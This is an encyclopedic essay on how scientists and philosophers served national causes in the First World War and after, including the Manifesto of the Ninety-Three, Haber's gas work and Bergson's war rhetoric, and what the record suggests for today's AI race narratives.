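# Scientists and philosophers in national war efforts, and what their record suggests for AI researchers

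## What does it mean for scientists or philosophers to take up a national cause?

Scientists and philosophers take up a national cause when they use their knowledge, or the reputation it has earned them, to help their own country in a conflict with another. The practice is old, but governments came to depend on it in the twentieth century. In 1914 professors on both sides defended their governments in print, and many then worked on gas, explosives and submarine detection. During the Second World War, physicists from several countries built the atomic bomb for the United States. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both kept large numbers of scientists permanently at work on weapons and strategy. Since about 2022, officials and company leaders, especially in the United States, have spoken of artificial intelligence (AI) in similar terms, as a contest with China that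 one side will win.

Scientists and philosophers have served national causes in several ways, and many served in more than one. Some signed public statements. In the Manifesto of the Ninety-Three, an appeal "To the Civilized World" of 4 October 1914, 93 German scholars and artists defended Germany's conduct of the war. Some worked on weapons, such as the German chemist Fritz Haber, who developed poison gas for the army. Others advised the government. By 1900, according to MacLeod in *Der wissenschaftliche Internationalismus in der Krise*, the Royal Society in London had become the British government's chief scientific adviser. And some argued that their own side was in the right. On 8 August 1914, the philosopher Henri Bergson told the French academy he presided over that the fight against Germany was one "of civilization against barbarism" (quoted in 1914-1918-online's *Making Sense of the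 War (Germany)*, 2014).

Bergson contributed to the war effort by describing the war, not by building anything. Nationalist framing describes expert work as part of a contest between nations, so that its worth depends on which nation gains. Under this framing, whether a new catalyst is good or bad news depends on the nationality of the chemist who found it. People can do weapons work without thinking this way. A refugee physicist who joined the American bomb project because he feared a Nazi bomb was fighting a regime, and he need not have cared whether Americans got the credit. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds the framing widespread in present-day AI policy, where officials and firms recast technical development as a "zero-sum contest between nations".

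The race narrative is the more specific claim that rivals are hurrying towards the same decisive technology and that the first to reach it wins. This claim can be wrong in several ways. Most basically, the rival may not be trying. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a critic on the supposed race between America and China: "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win." The rival may also be trying but far behind, or getting there first may settle much less than people expect.

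Someone can also take the rivalry seriously and still think racing is a mistake. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that the United States could lose such a race, that the race could lead to war, and that people rushing to build AI could lose control of it.

### Scientific internationalism before 1914

Scientific internationalism is the ideal that knowledge belongs to no nation and that scholars owe loyalty to colleagues everywhere. In the decades before the First World War, it was supported by offices, committees and scheduled meetings. From 1875, an International Bureau of Weights and Measures outside Paris maintained measurement standards. Fox (2017), in *The dream that never dies*, gives the star map begun in Paris in 1887 as a prime example of the spirit of the time. Twenty-two observatories across the world agreed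 to chart millions of stars, sharing their readings and following common rules.

The most ambitious of these bodies was the International Association of Academies, which delegates from ten academies agreed to form at Wiesbaden in October 1899. Academies are learned societies whose members elect one another, and in many countries they had official standing. Grau, in *Die Preußische Akademie und die Wiederanknüpfung internationaler Wissenschaftskontakte nach 1918*, counts 24 member academies by 1914, including those in Tokyo and Washington. They held five general assemblies between 1901 and 1913 and adopted 31 joint projects, among them an edition of the works of the philosopher Leibniz. By 1914 they had completed only one of the 31, and that one only in part. But the association was still active, and its next assembly was due in Berlin in 1916.

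Academies also elected foreign members, which was a personal honour as well as a channel for news. By Grau's count, on 31 July 1914 the Prussian academy in Berlin had 14 French corresponding members, and the Paris academies had 45 German ones.

Scientists also met at international congresses, a level below the academies. The International Congress of Applied Chemistry drew 4,100 chemists to Britain in 1909. Its speakers liked to say that chemistry belonged to no country. At the 1900 meeting in Paris, a colleague read out a statement from the honorary president, Marcellin Berthelot, that "Science has no nationality." Nearly all the listeners at such speeches came from Europe or the United States.

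International scientific meetings were still occasions for national pride. Governments nominated delegates to the chemistry congresses, the German chancellor sat on the organising committee in 1903, and at some meetings the orchestra played patriotic songs, which annoyed the French when the song was "Die Wacht am Rhein". The historian Paul Forman compared these meetings to the Olympic Games, which are meant to promote both fraternity and national victory. The comparison explains why national pride and international organisation grew together. A country could prove that its chemists led the world only if chemists elsewhere agreed on how to judge their work. International meetings could also prompt countries to organise at home. The British Academy (2019) traces its own foundation to the Wiesbaden meeting, which showed that Britain had no national body to represent the humanities abroad.

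Funding and the memory of war also tied scientists to the state. MacLeod writes that by the late nineteenth century scientists looked to their national governments for funds, which bound research to national prestige and so to the armed forces. Louis Pasteur had returned an honorary degree to the University of Bonn in protest at the bombardment of Paris in 1870. Five years later, the president of the French academy of sciences called the astronomers on an expedition to observe Venus crossing the sun "true soldiers of science".

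Fox finds that cosmopolitan ideals and national interests had coexisted in a shifting balance since at least the seventeenth century. Most scholars had never had to choose between the two before 1914, so it is misleading to describe them as cosmopolitans who suddenly changed their beliefs. Their internationalism covered how to behave at a congress, but not what a chemist owed foreign colleagues once their countries were at war. A saying attributed to Haber gives an answer, that a scientist belongs to the world in peacetime and to his nation in wartime. Fox could not find where Haber said it, though Haber described his institute in nearly those terms when he left it in 1933.

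### The security dilemma

Race narratives get some of their force from a real problem, the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel threatened and respond in kind. The political scientist Robert Jervis illustrates it with the British and German navies in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but that fleet could also raid German coasts, stop German trade and cut off German colonies, whatever British ministers intended. When Germany built a powerful navy before 1914, the British saw a weapon aimed at them. Jervis calls them half correct, because the German fleet was an anti-British instrument, but the British often overlooked the threat their own ships posed to Germany.

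He also reprints part of a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared three cases: only Britain builds a line, only Russia does, or both do. It favoured building because the worst outcome for Britain, by far, was for Russia alone to have a railway. It left out the case in which neither side builds. A race narrative omits the same case whenever it treats the rival's effort as fixed.

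Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends largely on what a state stands to lose if it holds back and the other side does not. His example is the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, a weapon far more powerful than the first atomic bombs. Opponents thought the American margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would mean near-certain catastrophe. It therefore matters a great deal whether a race narrative is right that the first to arrive wins everything, because falling behind would then be the worst possible loss. Rendall and colleagues expect the mere possibility of world dominance through superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human being, to create an intense dilemma of this kind.

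The idea explains how two states that would both accept the existing order can end up arming against each other, but it is not an argument for restraint towards a government set on conquest, as Hitler's was.

### The AI period, and a timeline

A frontier AI company trains the most capable AI models of its time, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do now. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, and it is the finishing line in most versions of the AI race narrative. Export controls are legal limits on selling or giving certain technology to other countries or their nationals. Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) explains that American controls on advanced chips aim to slow Chinese AI and give American developers more time. Some people inside and outside the companies instead favour pacing, which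 means limiting the speed of frontier AI development by agreement or by rule.

- 1914: German, British and French scholars publish rival declarations on the war.
- 1918–1919: Allied scientists set up an International Research Council and shut Germany out.
- 1938: Chemists in Berlin discover nuclear fission, the splitting of the atomic nucleus.
- 1945: The United States tests the first atomic bomb and drops two on Japan.
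- 1957: Scientists from both Cold War camps meet at Pugwash in Canada, an early case of unofficial diplomacy: security talks between experts who do not formally represent their governments.
- 1957–1961: Many Americans wrongly believe in a "missile gap", a large Soviet lead in long-range missiles.
- 2022: The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China.
- 2024: A US congressional commission calls for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.
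- 2025: The White House puts "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI plan, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, note.
- 2026: President Trump declares, in words that Rendall and colleagues quote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

### What a few cases can show

A small number of historical cases can show how an option comes to be missing from an adviser's list, or how a loyalty that was easy to keep in peacetime gives way in the first weeks of a war. They are poor evidence of how often such things happen. Even if experts had rallied to their government in all of ten famous disasters, we would learn very little from that until we also knew how often experts rallied and no disaster followed, and few people write books about those occasions. The best-known stories are well known partly because they ended in poison gas, ruined cities or public disgrace. The British scientists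 whose radar helped to defend their country in 1940 also served a national cause, but their example comes up less often in warnings to researchers because the cause was just and the radar worked.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. Critics of this practice object that a nuclear weapon is one narrow kind of military device, whereas AI has uses across the whole economy, is hard to detect and is developed largely by private firms. Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even when the two cases are not closely alike, because it can supply concepts, warn of what is unlikely to work, and make ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. This is a fair defence of borrowing ideas from the past, but not of using the past to forecast, since a concept can fit both the bomb and AI without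 showing how likely any outcome is.

Hindsight also distorts the picture. Physicists in America in 1942 could not look up how far the German atomic project had got, as anyone can now, and a fair judgement of what they did has to start from what they could have found out. Often that was little, even about their own side, because of compartmentalisation, the practice of telling each worker on a secret project only what his or her own task requires. Ignorance is a weaker excuse for a professor who vouches in public for events he has not looked into, because he could have waited or asked to see the evidence. A physicist whose government has no reliable intelligence to show him can do little better than guess, and a wrong guess may do far more harm in one direction than in the other.

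## How were the war manifestos of 1914 written and signed?

One of the first collective statements by scholars about the war was a British protest against fighting Germany, published in *The Times* and the *Manchester Guardian* on 1 August 1914, three days before Britain entered the war. *Wissenschaft at War* (O'Gorman, 2016), a study of British and German academic propaganda, lists the Cambridge theologian F. C. Burkitt, the Oxford theologian W. B. Selbie and the archaeologist W. M. Ramsay among the signers. They wrote of their friendships with German colleagues and of what Britain had learned from Germany, and they called a war against it for the sake of Serbia and Russia "a sin against civilization". Two days later, a British Neutrality Committee whose members included the Oxford classicist Gilbert Murray made a similar appeal. Sixty members of Cambridge University also signed an appeal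 for neutrality, according to *The Neutrality Party*, a cable of 3 August in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past.

By the end of the year several of these men had changed sides. Burkitt signed a reply to German theologians on 30 September. Selbie dismissed a later German answer as "a most unworthy piece of special pleading". In October Murray organised the British scholars' reply to the German professors. The physicist J. J. Thomson signed that reply and may also have signed the August protest, though O'Gorman does not name him among the protesters.

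The protesters had a reason unrelated to propaganda to change their minds. On 4 August German troops invaded Belgium, whose neutrality Prussia and Britain had both guaranteed by treaty. The protesters had objected on the Saturday to a war for Serbia and Russia, so they could support one for Belgium the following week without contradicting themselves. Nationality mattered too, since very few German scholars drew the same conclusion from the invasion.

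### The statements of August and September

German theologians were among the first to write to colleagues abroad. In an address to Protestant Christians dated August 1914, 29 signers complained of a "systematic network of lies" about Germany's part in starting the war. They included the church historian Adolf von Harnack and the philosopher Rudolf Eucken. The historians of Bonn University followed on 1 September. They conceded that the origins of the war would not be clear for many years, but declared that the diplomatic papers already published proved that Germany's enemies had forced the war on it. They added that Britain aimed to destroy Germany.

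Meanwhile, the British government was recruiting authors. On 2 September Charles Masterman, who ran the War Propaganda Bureau at Wellington House in London, invited writers there and asked for their help. *"Manifesto of the Ninety-Three" 1914* (Baranov, 2024) reports that about twenty came, including Arthur Conan Doyle, Thomas Hardy and H. G. Wells. Rudyard Kipling sent his apologies and promised to do whatever he could.

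On 18 September *The Times* printed a declaration with the names of 53 British writers. The New York Times, in *Famous British Authors Defend England's War* (1914), summed up their case in its headline by stating that Britain could not have stayed out "Without Dishonor". The writers appealed to Belgian neutrality and to Britain's duty towards small nations. According to Sieg (2014), in *Professoren im Propagandakrieg*, they also distinguished sharply between the good Germany of Goethe's Weimar and the brutal Germany of Prussian militarism. They meant this kindly, or at least tactfully, but they were inviting German scholars to disown an army in which their students were serving. Much of what German professors published that autumn answered this idea of two Germanies.

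### Drafting the Manifesto and collecting the names

On 9 September the liberal newspaper *Berliner Tageblatt* ran an article on how well British propaganda was doing in neutral Denmark. Baranov, who follows the historian Jürgen von Ungern-Sternberg's study of the Manifesto, finds that two people reacted separately. A businessman named Buchwald, acting on his own initiative, urged the dramatist Hermann Sudermann to write a reply. Captain Löhlein, the head of the German navy's news bureau, also wanted an answer, and he had contacts among Berlin writers and officials, including the playwright Ludwig Fulda and the city's deputy mayor, Georg Reicke.

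Fulda wrote the text with Sudermann's help. Reicke then sharpened it by opening six paragraphs with "It is not true", a form he took from Martin Luther's theses. O'Gorman notes that Matthias Erzberger, a Catholic politician who was setting up a semi-official agency for propaganda abroad, was also involved.

The German navy had long worked with professors. From 1897 a group of historians and economists campaigned in the press for Admiral Tirpitz's battle fleet, and one of them, Ernst Levy von Halle, joined the naval information bureau to supply scholarly arguments for the fleet.

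Fulda, Sudermann and Reicke all belonged to the Goethebund, an association that artists and scholars founded in March 1900 to fight the Lex Heinze, a bill for stricter censorship of the theatre and other public performances. Sieg describes the men behind the Manifesto as left-liberals who had opposed the Kaiser's cultural policy for more than a decade.

The three Goethebund writers who wrote the Manifesto had a good record of standing up to the government. Accounts often credit it instead to the conservative classicist Ulrich von Wilamowitz-Moellendorff, which makes it look like the work of a Prussian nobleman defending his own caste. The historian Fritz Fischer credited Wilamowitz, as Sieg points out, and the abstract to an online edition of *The Manifesto of the Ninety-Three* (1914) still does. Ungern-Sternberg, in his article for 1914-1918-online, credits the Goethebund writers, and attributes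 to Wilamowitz the declaration of university teachers that came out twelve days later.

The organisers hoped for forty or fifty names. They chose not to approach politicians, industrialists, senior officials or firm pacifists such as Albert Einstein. They telegraphed most of the people they did approach, asking them to support a protest against foreign lies, and most agreed without seeing the full text. The economist Lujo Brentano admitted in 1916 that he had signed without reading it. The mathematician David Hilbert was one of the few who refused.

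Baranov traces this casual way of signing to the Goethebund, whose members were used to lending their names at short notice. The habit did little harm in a campaign against censorship, because professors knew what they thought about banning a play. But in September 1914 they relied on a telegram to vouch for the behaviour of soldiers in Belgian towns they had not visited.

According to a count O'Gorman cites, 58 of the 93 signers were professors at German universities. MacLeod lists seventeen artists, twelve theologians, nine poets, and twelve scientists who had won a Nobel Prize or would later win one. The scientists included Haber, the physicist Max Planck, and Wilhelm Röntgen, who discovered X-rays. The appeal appeared on 4 October, and its promoters distributed it in ten languages and fourteen countries.

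### The six denials

The signers began by claiming that neither the German people nor the government nor the Kaiser had wanted the war, and that Germany "did its utmost to prevent it". Historians still disagree about who was most to blame. In the 1960s Fischer argued that German leaders had consciously chosen war. In O'Gorman's survey of later work, Christopher Clark and Sean McMeekin put more of the responsibility on Russia and France, while Margaret MacMillan stresses Austria-Hungary's determination to fight Serbia, Germany's decision to back it at all costs and Russia's haste to mobilise. A German professor in 1914 could therefore honestly have said that his country was not solely guilty, but none of these historians makes the much stronger claim that it had done its utmost for peace.

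The signers denied that Germany had maliciously violated Belgium's neutrality. They asserted that France and Britain were "demonstrably determined to violate it", that Belgium had agreed to this, and that waiting for them would have been suicide. They gave no evidence for these claims. The German embassy in Washington did not issue its statement alleging a Belgian-British plot until 13 October, nine days after the Manifesto appeared, according to the contents of The New York Times' *Current History* (1915). France had promised on 31 July to respect Belgian neutrality, and Germany had refused to make the same promise.

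The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had also told the German parliament on 4 August that Belgium's protest was justified. British theologians reminded Harnack of this admission in a letter published in *New York Times Current History*. The Manifesto's signers thus claimed more for the German case than the chancellor had.

Two of the denials concerned the army's conduct in Belgium. The signers wrote that German soldiers had not harmed the life or property of a single Belgian except in "the most desperate self-defense", and that civilians kept shooting at them from ambush. They also wrote that the troops had reluctantly shelled one district of Louvain, a university town east of Brussels, after the inhabitants treacherously attacked them. According to Baranov, German forces killed 248 people there without trial. Fire also destroyed the library of the Catholic university.

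O'Gorman attributes the German denials to a deep-seated belief in an imaginary Belgian guerrilla war, so the signers could have been sincere but wrong. They were not fully candid about Louvain's buildings, however. They said that the famous Town Hall was intact and that German soldiers had saved it from the flames, but they didn't mention the library, whose loss upset scholars abroad most.

The signers next denied that Germany had broken international law and accused the other side of breaking it. They complained of women and children butchered by "wild Russian hordes", and of the Allies setting what they called Mongolians and Negroes against the white race. Russian professors, many of whom had studied in Germany, were the first to answer. Sieg thinks they were right to reject the talk of hordes. He adds that they knew hardly anything about how Russian troops had devastated East Prussia,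 and that most of them ignored the treatment of Russia's Jews, whom their countrymen were blaming for the defeat at Tannenberg.

The last denial answered the idea that there were two Germanies, one of militarism and one of culture. The signers denied that the enemy could fight German militarism without also fighting German culture. They said that the army had protected that culture for centuries and that army and people were one. Historical records could not prove or disprove such a claim. It was disastrous as propaganda, because the signers were telling neutral readers that the poets and chemists they admired supported everything the army did.

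The signers ended the appeal by asking foreign colleagues to believe them, and pledged "our names and our honor". Franz von Liszt, a Berlin law professor who helped bring about the appeal, had made the same argument in an essay of 7 September. He wrote that colleagues abroad knew the German scholars and their work, and so had no right to doubt their sincerity. But the dispute was about what had happened in Belgium, and a reputation for careful work in chemistry or Greek was no evidence about that.

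### The declaration of 16 October and the foreign replies

Wilamowitz's declaration of the university teachers came out on 16 October. One historian counts 3,016 signatures, while the German foreign office's propaganda centre counted 3,125. The signers came from every university in the country and included far more ordinary lecturers than the signers of the Manifesto, which had drawn on the famous. The short text dealt only with the British attempt to separate German learning from the German army. The signers insisted that the two supported each other and that the army was fighting for the whole culture of Europe. O'Gorman finds that the declaration was popular in German universities and had little effect anywhere else.

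The British *Reply to the German Professors* appeared in *The Times* on 21 October with 118 names, which Murray had collected with the support of Wellington House. The signers included the physicists Lord Rayleigh and W. H. Bragg, the composer Edward Elgar, and William Crookes, the president of the Royal Society. The *Reply* expressed admiration for German scholarship, suggested that the German government kept the truth from its scholars, and reminded them that "it is the duty of learned men to make sure of their facts".

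The British case was better argued than the German one. The British signers quoted the German government's own collection of documents, in which Berlin admitted that it knew an Austrian attack on Serbia might bring in Russia and that it had not advised Austria to give way. A reader in New York could look this up. But the signers went well beyond the documents when they described a German plan to humble Russia and France one after the other and then "settle accounts with Great Britain".

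They also trusted their own government's papers, which had flaws. The first edition of the British Blue Book, the official collection of diplomatic correspondence, printed a dispatch dated 30 July with an enclosure dated 31 July. The second edition dropped the dates, and the third added a footnote. In December, German theologians cited signs of tampering as a reason to distrust the whole volume.

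France had its own propaganda office, the Maison de la Presse, though Sieg thinks French intellectuals needed little help justifying the war because a hostile army was on their soil. Two French economists, Yves Guyot and Daniel Bellet, exchanged open letters with Brentano, and *Current History* printed their "Reply from France" next to the German and British statements.

All sides cared most about neutral readers, above all Americans, and the Manifesto did badly with them. In Papers Past's *American Verdict on the War*, Samuel Harden Church, president of the Carnegie Institute in Pittsburgh, told one of the signers that it gave him "a feeling of pity" to see Germans begging so hard for America's good opinion.

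The exchange continued into 1915, when 150 Germans signed an answer to the British reply. They explained that they had kept silent for months because even truthful and highly educated men no longer seemed able to understand each other. In a proclamation reproduced by the Polish research consortium DARIAH-PL, German physicists listed eight British physicists who had signed the October reply, including Thomson, and announced that relations with colleagues in enemy countries would have to change. They also noted that two signers had already withdrawn their names.

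### The war-aims petitions of 1915

Every German statement of 1914 described the war as defensive, but by the summer of 1915 many German professors were asking the government to annex foreign territory. The military censors forbade newspapers to discuss what Germany should demand if it won, but allowed private petitions to the government. Professors were used to writing petitions, and Ungern-Sternberg thinks these rules gave them more political influence than they normally had.

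Reinhold Seeberg, a Berlin theologian who had signed the Manifesto, submitted a petition on 20 June 1915 with 1,347 signatures, 352 of them from university teachers. He had prepared it with the industrialist Alfred Hugenberg and with Heinrich Claß, the leader of the Pan-German League, a nationalist pressure group. The petition's programme closely resembled one that Erzberger had drawn up on 2 September 1914, which called for large annexations in east and west and for heavy reparations. Erzberger had written these plans for conquest a month before the Manifesto, which he helped to bring about, presented Germany as the victim of an attack.

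The historian Hans Delbrück and Theodor Wolff, the editor of the *Berliner Tageblatt*, answered on 9 July with a more moderate petition, which had 141 signers. Delbrück's circle wanted a negotiated peace but did not rule out territorial gains in the east.

The totals are a poor guide to academic opinion, even though the call for annexation drew almost ten times as many signatures as the moderate one. Seeberg had a political league and an industrialist to help him find names, and about three-quarters of his signers did not teach at a university. More than 3,000 academics had signed the declaration of October 1914. Even if all 352 of Seeberg's university teachers were among them, they would make up only about one in nine of that declaration's signers. On this evidence, far fewer German professors signed up for conquest than declared loyalty to the army, which nearly all of them did.

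Brentano and Seeberg both signed the Manifesto, though they belonged to opposite wings of German politics. The organisers could bring such men together in 1914 because they didn't ask them what Germany should do after it won. When that question came up, German scholars split into two camps, each with its own committee.

### Fritz Haber, from signature to gas

Most of the scholars who wrote pamphlets came from the humanities. Twenty-three historians wrote for the Oxford series of war pamphlets. O'Gorman attributes this partly to historians being better equipped to write about the causes of a war, and partly to scientists having more tangible work to do, on munitions and medicine. Haber signed the Manifesto, but his other contributions to the German war effort were greater.

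Haber directed the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physical Chemistry in the Berlin suburb of Dahlem. Before the war he had found a way to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, which farmers needed for fertiliser. Ammonia could also be turned into nitrates for explosives, which Germany needed after the British blockade cut off its usual supply from Chile. Haber then proposed releasing chlorine from steel cylinders so that the wind would carry it over enemy trenches, and he helped to train the troops who would do it. On 22 April 1915, they opened the cylinders under his supervision near Ypres in Belgium.

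Haber's wife, the chemist Clara Immerwahr, killed herself early in May. MacLeod notes that Haber left home the next morning to oversee the gas offensive on the Russian front.

In October 1914 Haber signed the Manifesto, which claimed that Germany respected international law in its conduct of the war. Six and a half months later, German forces released gas from cylinders at Ypres. The Hague Declaration of 1899 banned projectiles designed to spread asphyxiating gas, and German officials could argue that a cylinder is not a projectile. But the Hague rules of 1907 also prohibited poison and poisoned weapons, which makes that defence look like a quibble.

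Haber worked on poison gas because he had a skill the German army could use and was eager to offer it, not because he had signed the manifesto. A theologian who felt the same way could only have helped by writing. Planck signed the same text and built no weapons, and many chemists in Britain and France later worked on gas without having signed it.

### Why they signed

Readers abroad took the Manifesto for a spontaneous outburst by indignant professors, but Tel Aviv University's *Aufruf an die Kulturwelt* calls it "the brainchild of a government propaganda office." That slightly overstates the government's role, because Buchwald approached Sudermann without prompting from the navy. Ungern-Sternberg thinks the government bureaus mattered little, because the authors firmly believed what they wrote.

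He is right about the authors, but the bureaus also affected the result. Löhlein's office and Wellington House both helped turn private indignation into long lists of names, and both knew how to get a text into foreign newspapers. They also misled the public about who had organised the statements, even where every signer meant what he said.

Private letters are the best evidence that the belief was sincere. In 1915 Friedrich Loofs, a German theologian who had signed the August address, corresponded with William Sanday of Oxford, who had signed the British reply. Loofs had nothing to gain from repeating propaganda to an old friend. He assured Sanday of his unchanged regard but still maintained that the invasion of Belgium had been necessary for Germany's safety.

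The signers relied on their government for their claims about what had happened at Louvain, since belief in the national cause could not have informed them. Sieg finds that most of them trusted the integrity of Germany's political leaders and blamed the war on its neighbours' economic envy. Army commanders censored the German press from the first days of the war, so a professor in Berlin read little that might have shaken this trust, though he could still have noticed that he was reading only one side.

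These men also wanted to be useful. Most were too old to fight, and their lecture halls had emptied as their students left for the front, from which many wrote back to them. Ungern-Sternberg describes the "agreeable feeling that they were needed" as the public turned to scholars and clergymen to explain what was happening. That feeling is part of the reason for the haste. Brentano could have asked to see the text and answered a week later, and he would have lost only the sense of having responded at once when his country called.

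Of these explanations, trust in official reports best explains the false statements about Belgium, and at least one signer recognised this at the time. On 7 October, three days after the Manifesto appeared, the historian Eduard Meyer wrote to the archaeologist Theodor Wiegand that he could not believe it would help. "We affirm things about which we know nothing", he wrote. The signers knew only that they believed their own authorities, he said, and that would not convince cool judges. He was annoyed that the government had not published documents and was leaving professors to fill the gap. Even so, he became one of the leading academic advocates of unrestricted submarine warfare, which Germany declared on 1 February 1917 and which did much to bring the United States into the war against Germany.

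## How did philosophers justify the First World War, and which of them objected?

Unlike the signers of the Manifesto, who had vouched for particular facts, philosophers who wrote about the war under their own names mostly explained what it meant, which was harder to check. Bergson, among the first to do so, told his academy on 8 August 1914 that France was fighting for civilisation against barbarism. He added that everyone already felt this, but that a body devoted to psychological, moral and social questions had a particular authority to say it. He said the academy was doing "its simple scientific duty" by pointing out Germany's "regression to a state of savagery" (translated in Sinclair, 2016, *Bergson's Philosophy of Will and the War of 1914–1918*).

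Bergson called his condemnation of Germany "scientific" four days after German troops entered Belgium, but he had not conducted an investigation and named no observation that could have counted against his finding. A Frenchman could condemn the invasion without any science, so the word "scientific" added only prestige. That prestige was useful. Somsen (2020) describes how Bergson presented himself as a neutral arbiter, and how the French government sent him on a secret mission to Washington in early 1917 to persuade President Wilson, who disliked partisanship, to enter the war.

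Bergson gave his reasons in a second address, on 12 December 1914, which appeared in English as *The Meaning of the War*. He applied to states an idea from *Creative Evolution* (1907), where he had explained living things by an *élan vital*, a creative impulse that keeps producing new forms against the resistance of inert matter. The German states, he argued, could have grown together slowly, as an organism does, and kept their variety. Instead Bismarck imposed the methods of Prussia, which its kings had assembled from conquered provinces and ran like a machine. In Bergson's account, Bismarck took Alsace and part of Lorraine so that France would stay hostile and Germany would have to stay armed. Industry then allied itself with the army. A king who wants land can absorb only a province or two at a time, but the desire for markets and raw materials has no such limit, so German ambition grew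 to cover the whole world. Bergson concluded that France could renew itself because it was a living force, while the German machine could only wear out.

Sinclair thinks the account of industrial total war may have been prescient, but calls its application to Germany alone propaganda, since Britain and France had also spread their commerce and armies around the globe. In 1923 Bergson himself wrote of a "secret force" that had driven the French to colonise since their defeat in 1870. The historian Hew Strachan (2001), in *The Ideas of 1914*, points to a plainer mistake. Once Britain had joined the war, the Allies' combined national income was 60 per cent higher than that of Germany and its partners, so a war of machines favoured France. German generals knew they had fewer resources, and by the end of 1914 Moltke, too, was placing his hopes in spirit, in his case "the high idealism of the German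 people".

### The ideas of 1914

German scholars had a harder time justifying the war. Britain and France could say they were fighting for freedom and democracy, provided they didn't mention their alliance with tsarist Russia. According to 1914-1918-online, nobody could really say what Germany was fighting for beyond its own preservation and its rank in Europe. The "ideas of 1914" were meant to supply a larger purpose. The encyclopedia credits the phrase to the German social theorist Johann Plenge, though the Swedish scholar Rudolf Kjellén had already used it as a title in 1915. Kjellén associated the French Revolution of 1789 with freedom, and what he saw as a German revolution under way in 1914 with order and responsibility.

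Plenge (1916), in *1789 and 1914*, argued that the freedom of 1789 was only one stage in the history of freedom, suited to an "empty, atomistic, individual will". He thought people with this idea of freedom see their state as a crowd of separate wills and cannot act together when they most need to. In his view, Germans had overcome this on 2 August 1914, when mobilisation joined every economic and political power into a whole "in which all live with the same stake". As proof that individualism had failed, he cited British profiteers and the threats of British miners and railwaymen to strike during the war. This was poor proof, because several hundred thousand German workers, many of them in munitions, also went on strike in January 1918.

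The theologian and philosopher Ernst Troeltsch made a more careful case. He described German freedom as a balance between public duty, which the citizen accepts willingly, and an inner life that the state leaves alone, and he traced it to the Lutheran church. Abroad, he wrote, Germany wanted "freedom of coexistence for various peoples" and had no wish to make them all alike. His argument has merit, since a person can be free from interference and still be powerless, and people often gain by binding themselves to a common undertaking. But it justifies Germans only in valuing their own institutions, not in marching through Belgium. Kjellén promised that Germany would offer the world "leadership without domination," but, as Strachan points out, Germany first had to become a world power by winning the war.

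Other writers praised the war itself. The economist Werner Sombart (1915) began *Merchants and Heroes* by declaring that all great wars are religious wars. The Allies described this one as a war between the ideas of 1789 and German militarism. Sombart accepted this division but preferred to call the two sides merchants and heroes, and he described militarism as "Faust and Zarathustra and Beethoven scores in the trenches". He wrote that the English pursued comfort and profit and regarded the state as a necessary evil. He thought that heroes answer the call of duty and are ready to sacrifice themselves, and that war gives a whole people the chance to do so.

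Sombart had for years criticized commercialism as a fault of German society. In 1915 he redirected that criticism at England, according to the 1914-1918-online article on him. Bergson had done something similar with his opposition between life and matter. Both men already had a theory with a good side and a bad side, and when war came they identified the good side with their own country and the bad side with the enemy.

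According to Strachan, the philosopher Max Scheler thought that whether a war was just depended more on how deeply the people fighting were committed to the ideas at stake than on the quality of those ideas. French and German soldiers could both meet this standard, so nobody in 1914 could have used it to decide which side to support, or whether to fight at all.

### Did German philosophy cause German conduct?

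The British social philosopher L. T. Hobhouse had wanted Britain to stay neutral in 1914. In the summer of 1917 he was in a garden in Highgate, making notes on Hegel's theory of freedom, when German aircraft bombed London. In the dedication of *The Metaphysical Theory of the State* to his son, an airman, Hobhouse (1918) wrote that he had seen in the raid "the visible and tangible outcome of a false and wicked doctrine".

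Hobhouse's lectures contain a better argument than the dedication. He held that we should ask separately how an institution works and whether it is good. He argued that Hegel confused the two questions by teaching that the real world is as it ought to be and that the state is the divine idea on earth. If that is so, individuals exist for the sake of the state, and their suffering is a necessary part of a perfect whole. A citizen who believes this has no grounds for calling a law unjust. Whether or not this is fair to Hegel, it is a serious objection to the view itself.

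Hobhouse blamed Hegel's theory of the state for the German air raids, but he did not show how one led to the other. The living philosopher he criticised most was an Englishman, Bernard Bosanquet, and *Philosophers at War*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, describes German idealism as the dominant movement in British philosophy in 1914. If Hegel's theory led to the air raids, Hobhouse needed to explain why decades of its influence in British universities had not made Britain more Prussian.

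In *Deutschland über alles*, the French sociologist Émile Durkheim (1915) addressed neutrals who could not believe that a nation as civilised as Germany had done what the Allies alleged. He argued that the alleged acts were credible because they followed logically from a German mentality, which he reconstructed from the work of Heinrich von Treitschke, a Berlin historian and friend of Bismarck who had died in 1896. Treitschke held that the state was power and could accept no authority above it. It therefore signed every treaty on the unstated condition that circumstances stayed the same, and it alone judged whether they had. He thought small states were hardly states at all, because they could not assert themselves. Durkheim concluded that anyone who accepted these views would find the invasion of Belgium natural and lawful.

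Durkheim had some good evidence. Harnack, the church historian, had defended the invasion in a letter to British Protestants by appealing to a law of necessity that breaks iron, and a contract even more easily. But Durkheim concedes in a footnote that Treitschke condemned the needless destruction of works of art, advised armies to respect private property, and granted that modern conscience forbids burning towns and villages. This damages Durkheim's case, because the soldiers who burned Louvain were acting against what Treitschke wrote in those passages.

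Durkheim also chose which German to read, and said he took Treitschke because he was representative of the thinking of those around him. Karsenti (2018), in *Durkheim, Germany, War, Europe*, points out that after a study trip to Germany in 1885–86, Durkheim had written about Wundt, Schmoller and other German scholars, to whom French sociology owed a good deal, without mentioning Treitschke. Karsenti still defends the pamphlet as a diagnosis of a disorder that threatened any European state that put itself above law and society. This reading is generous, since the pamphlet belonged to a propaganda series and discussed the disorder only in Germans.

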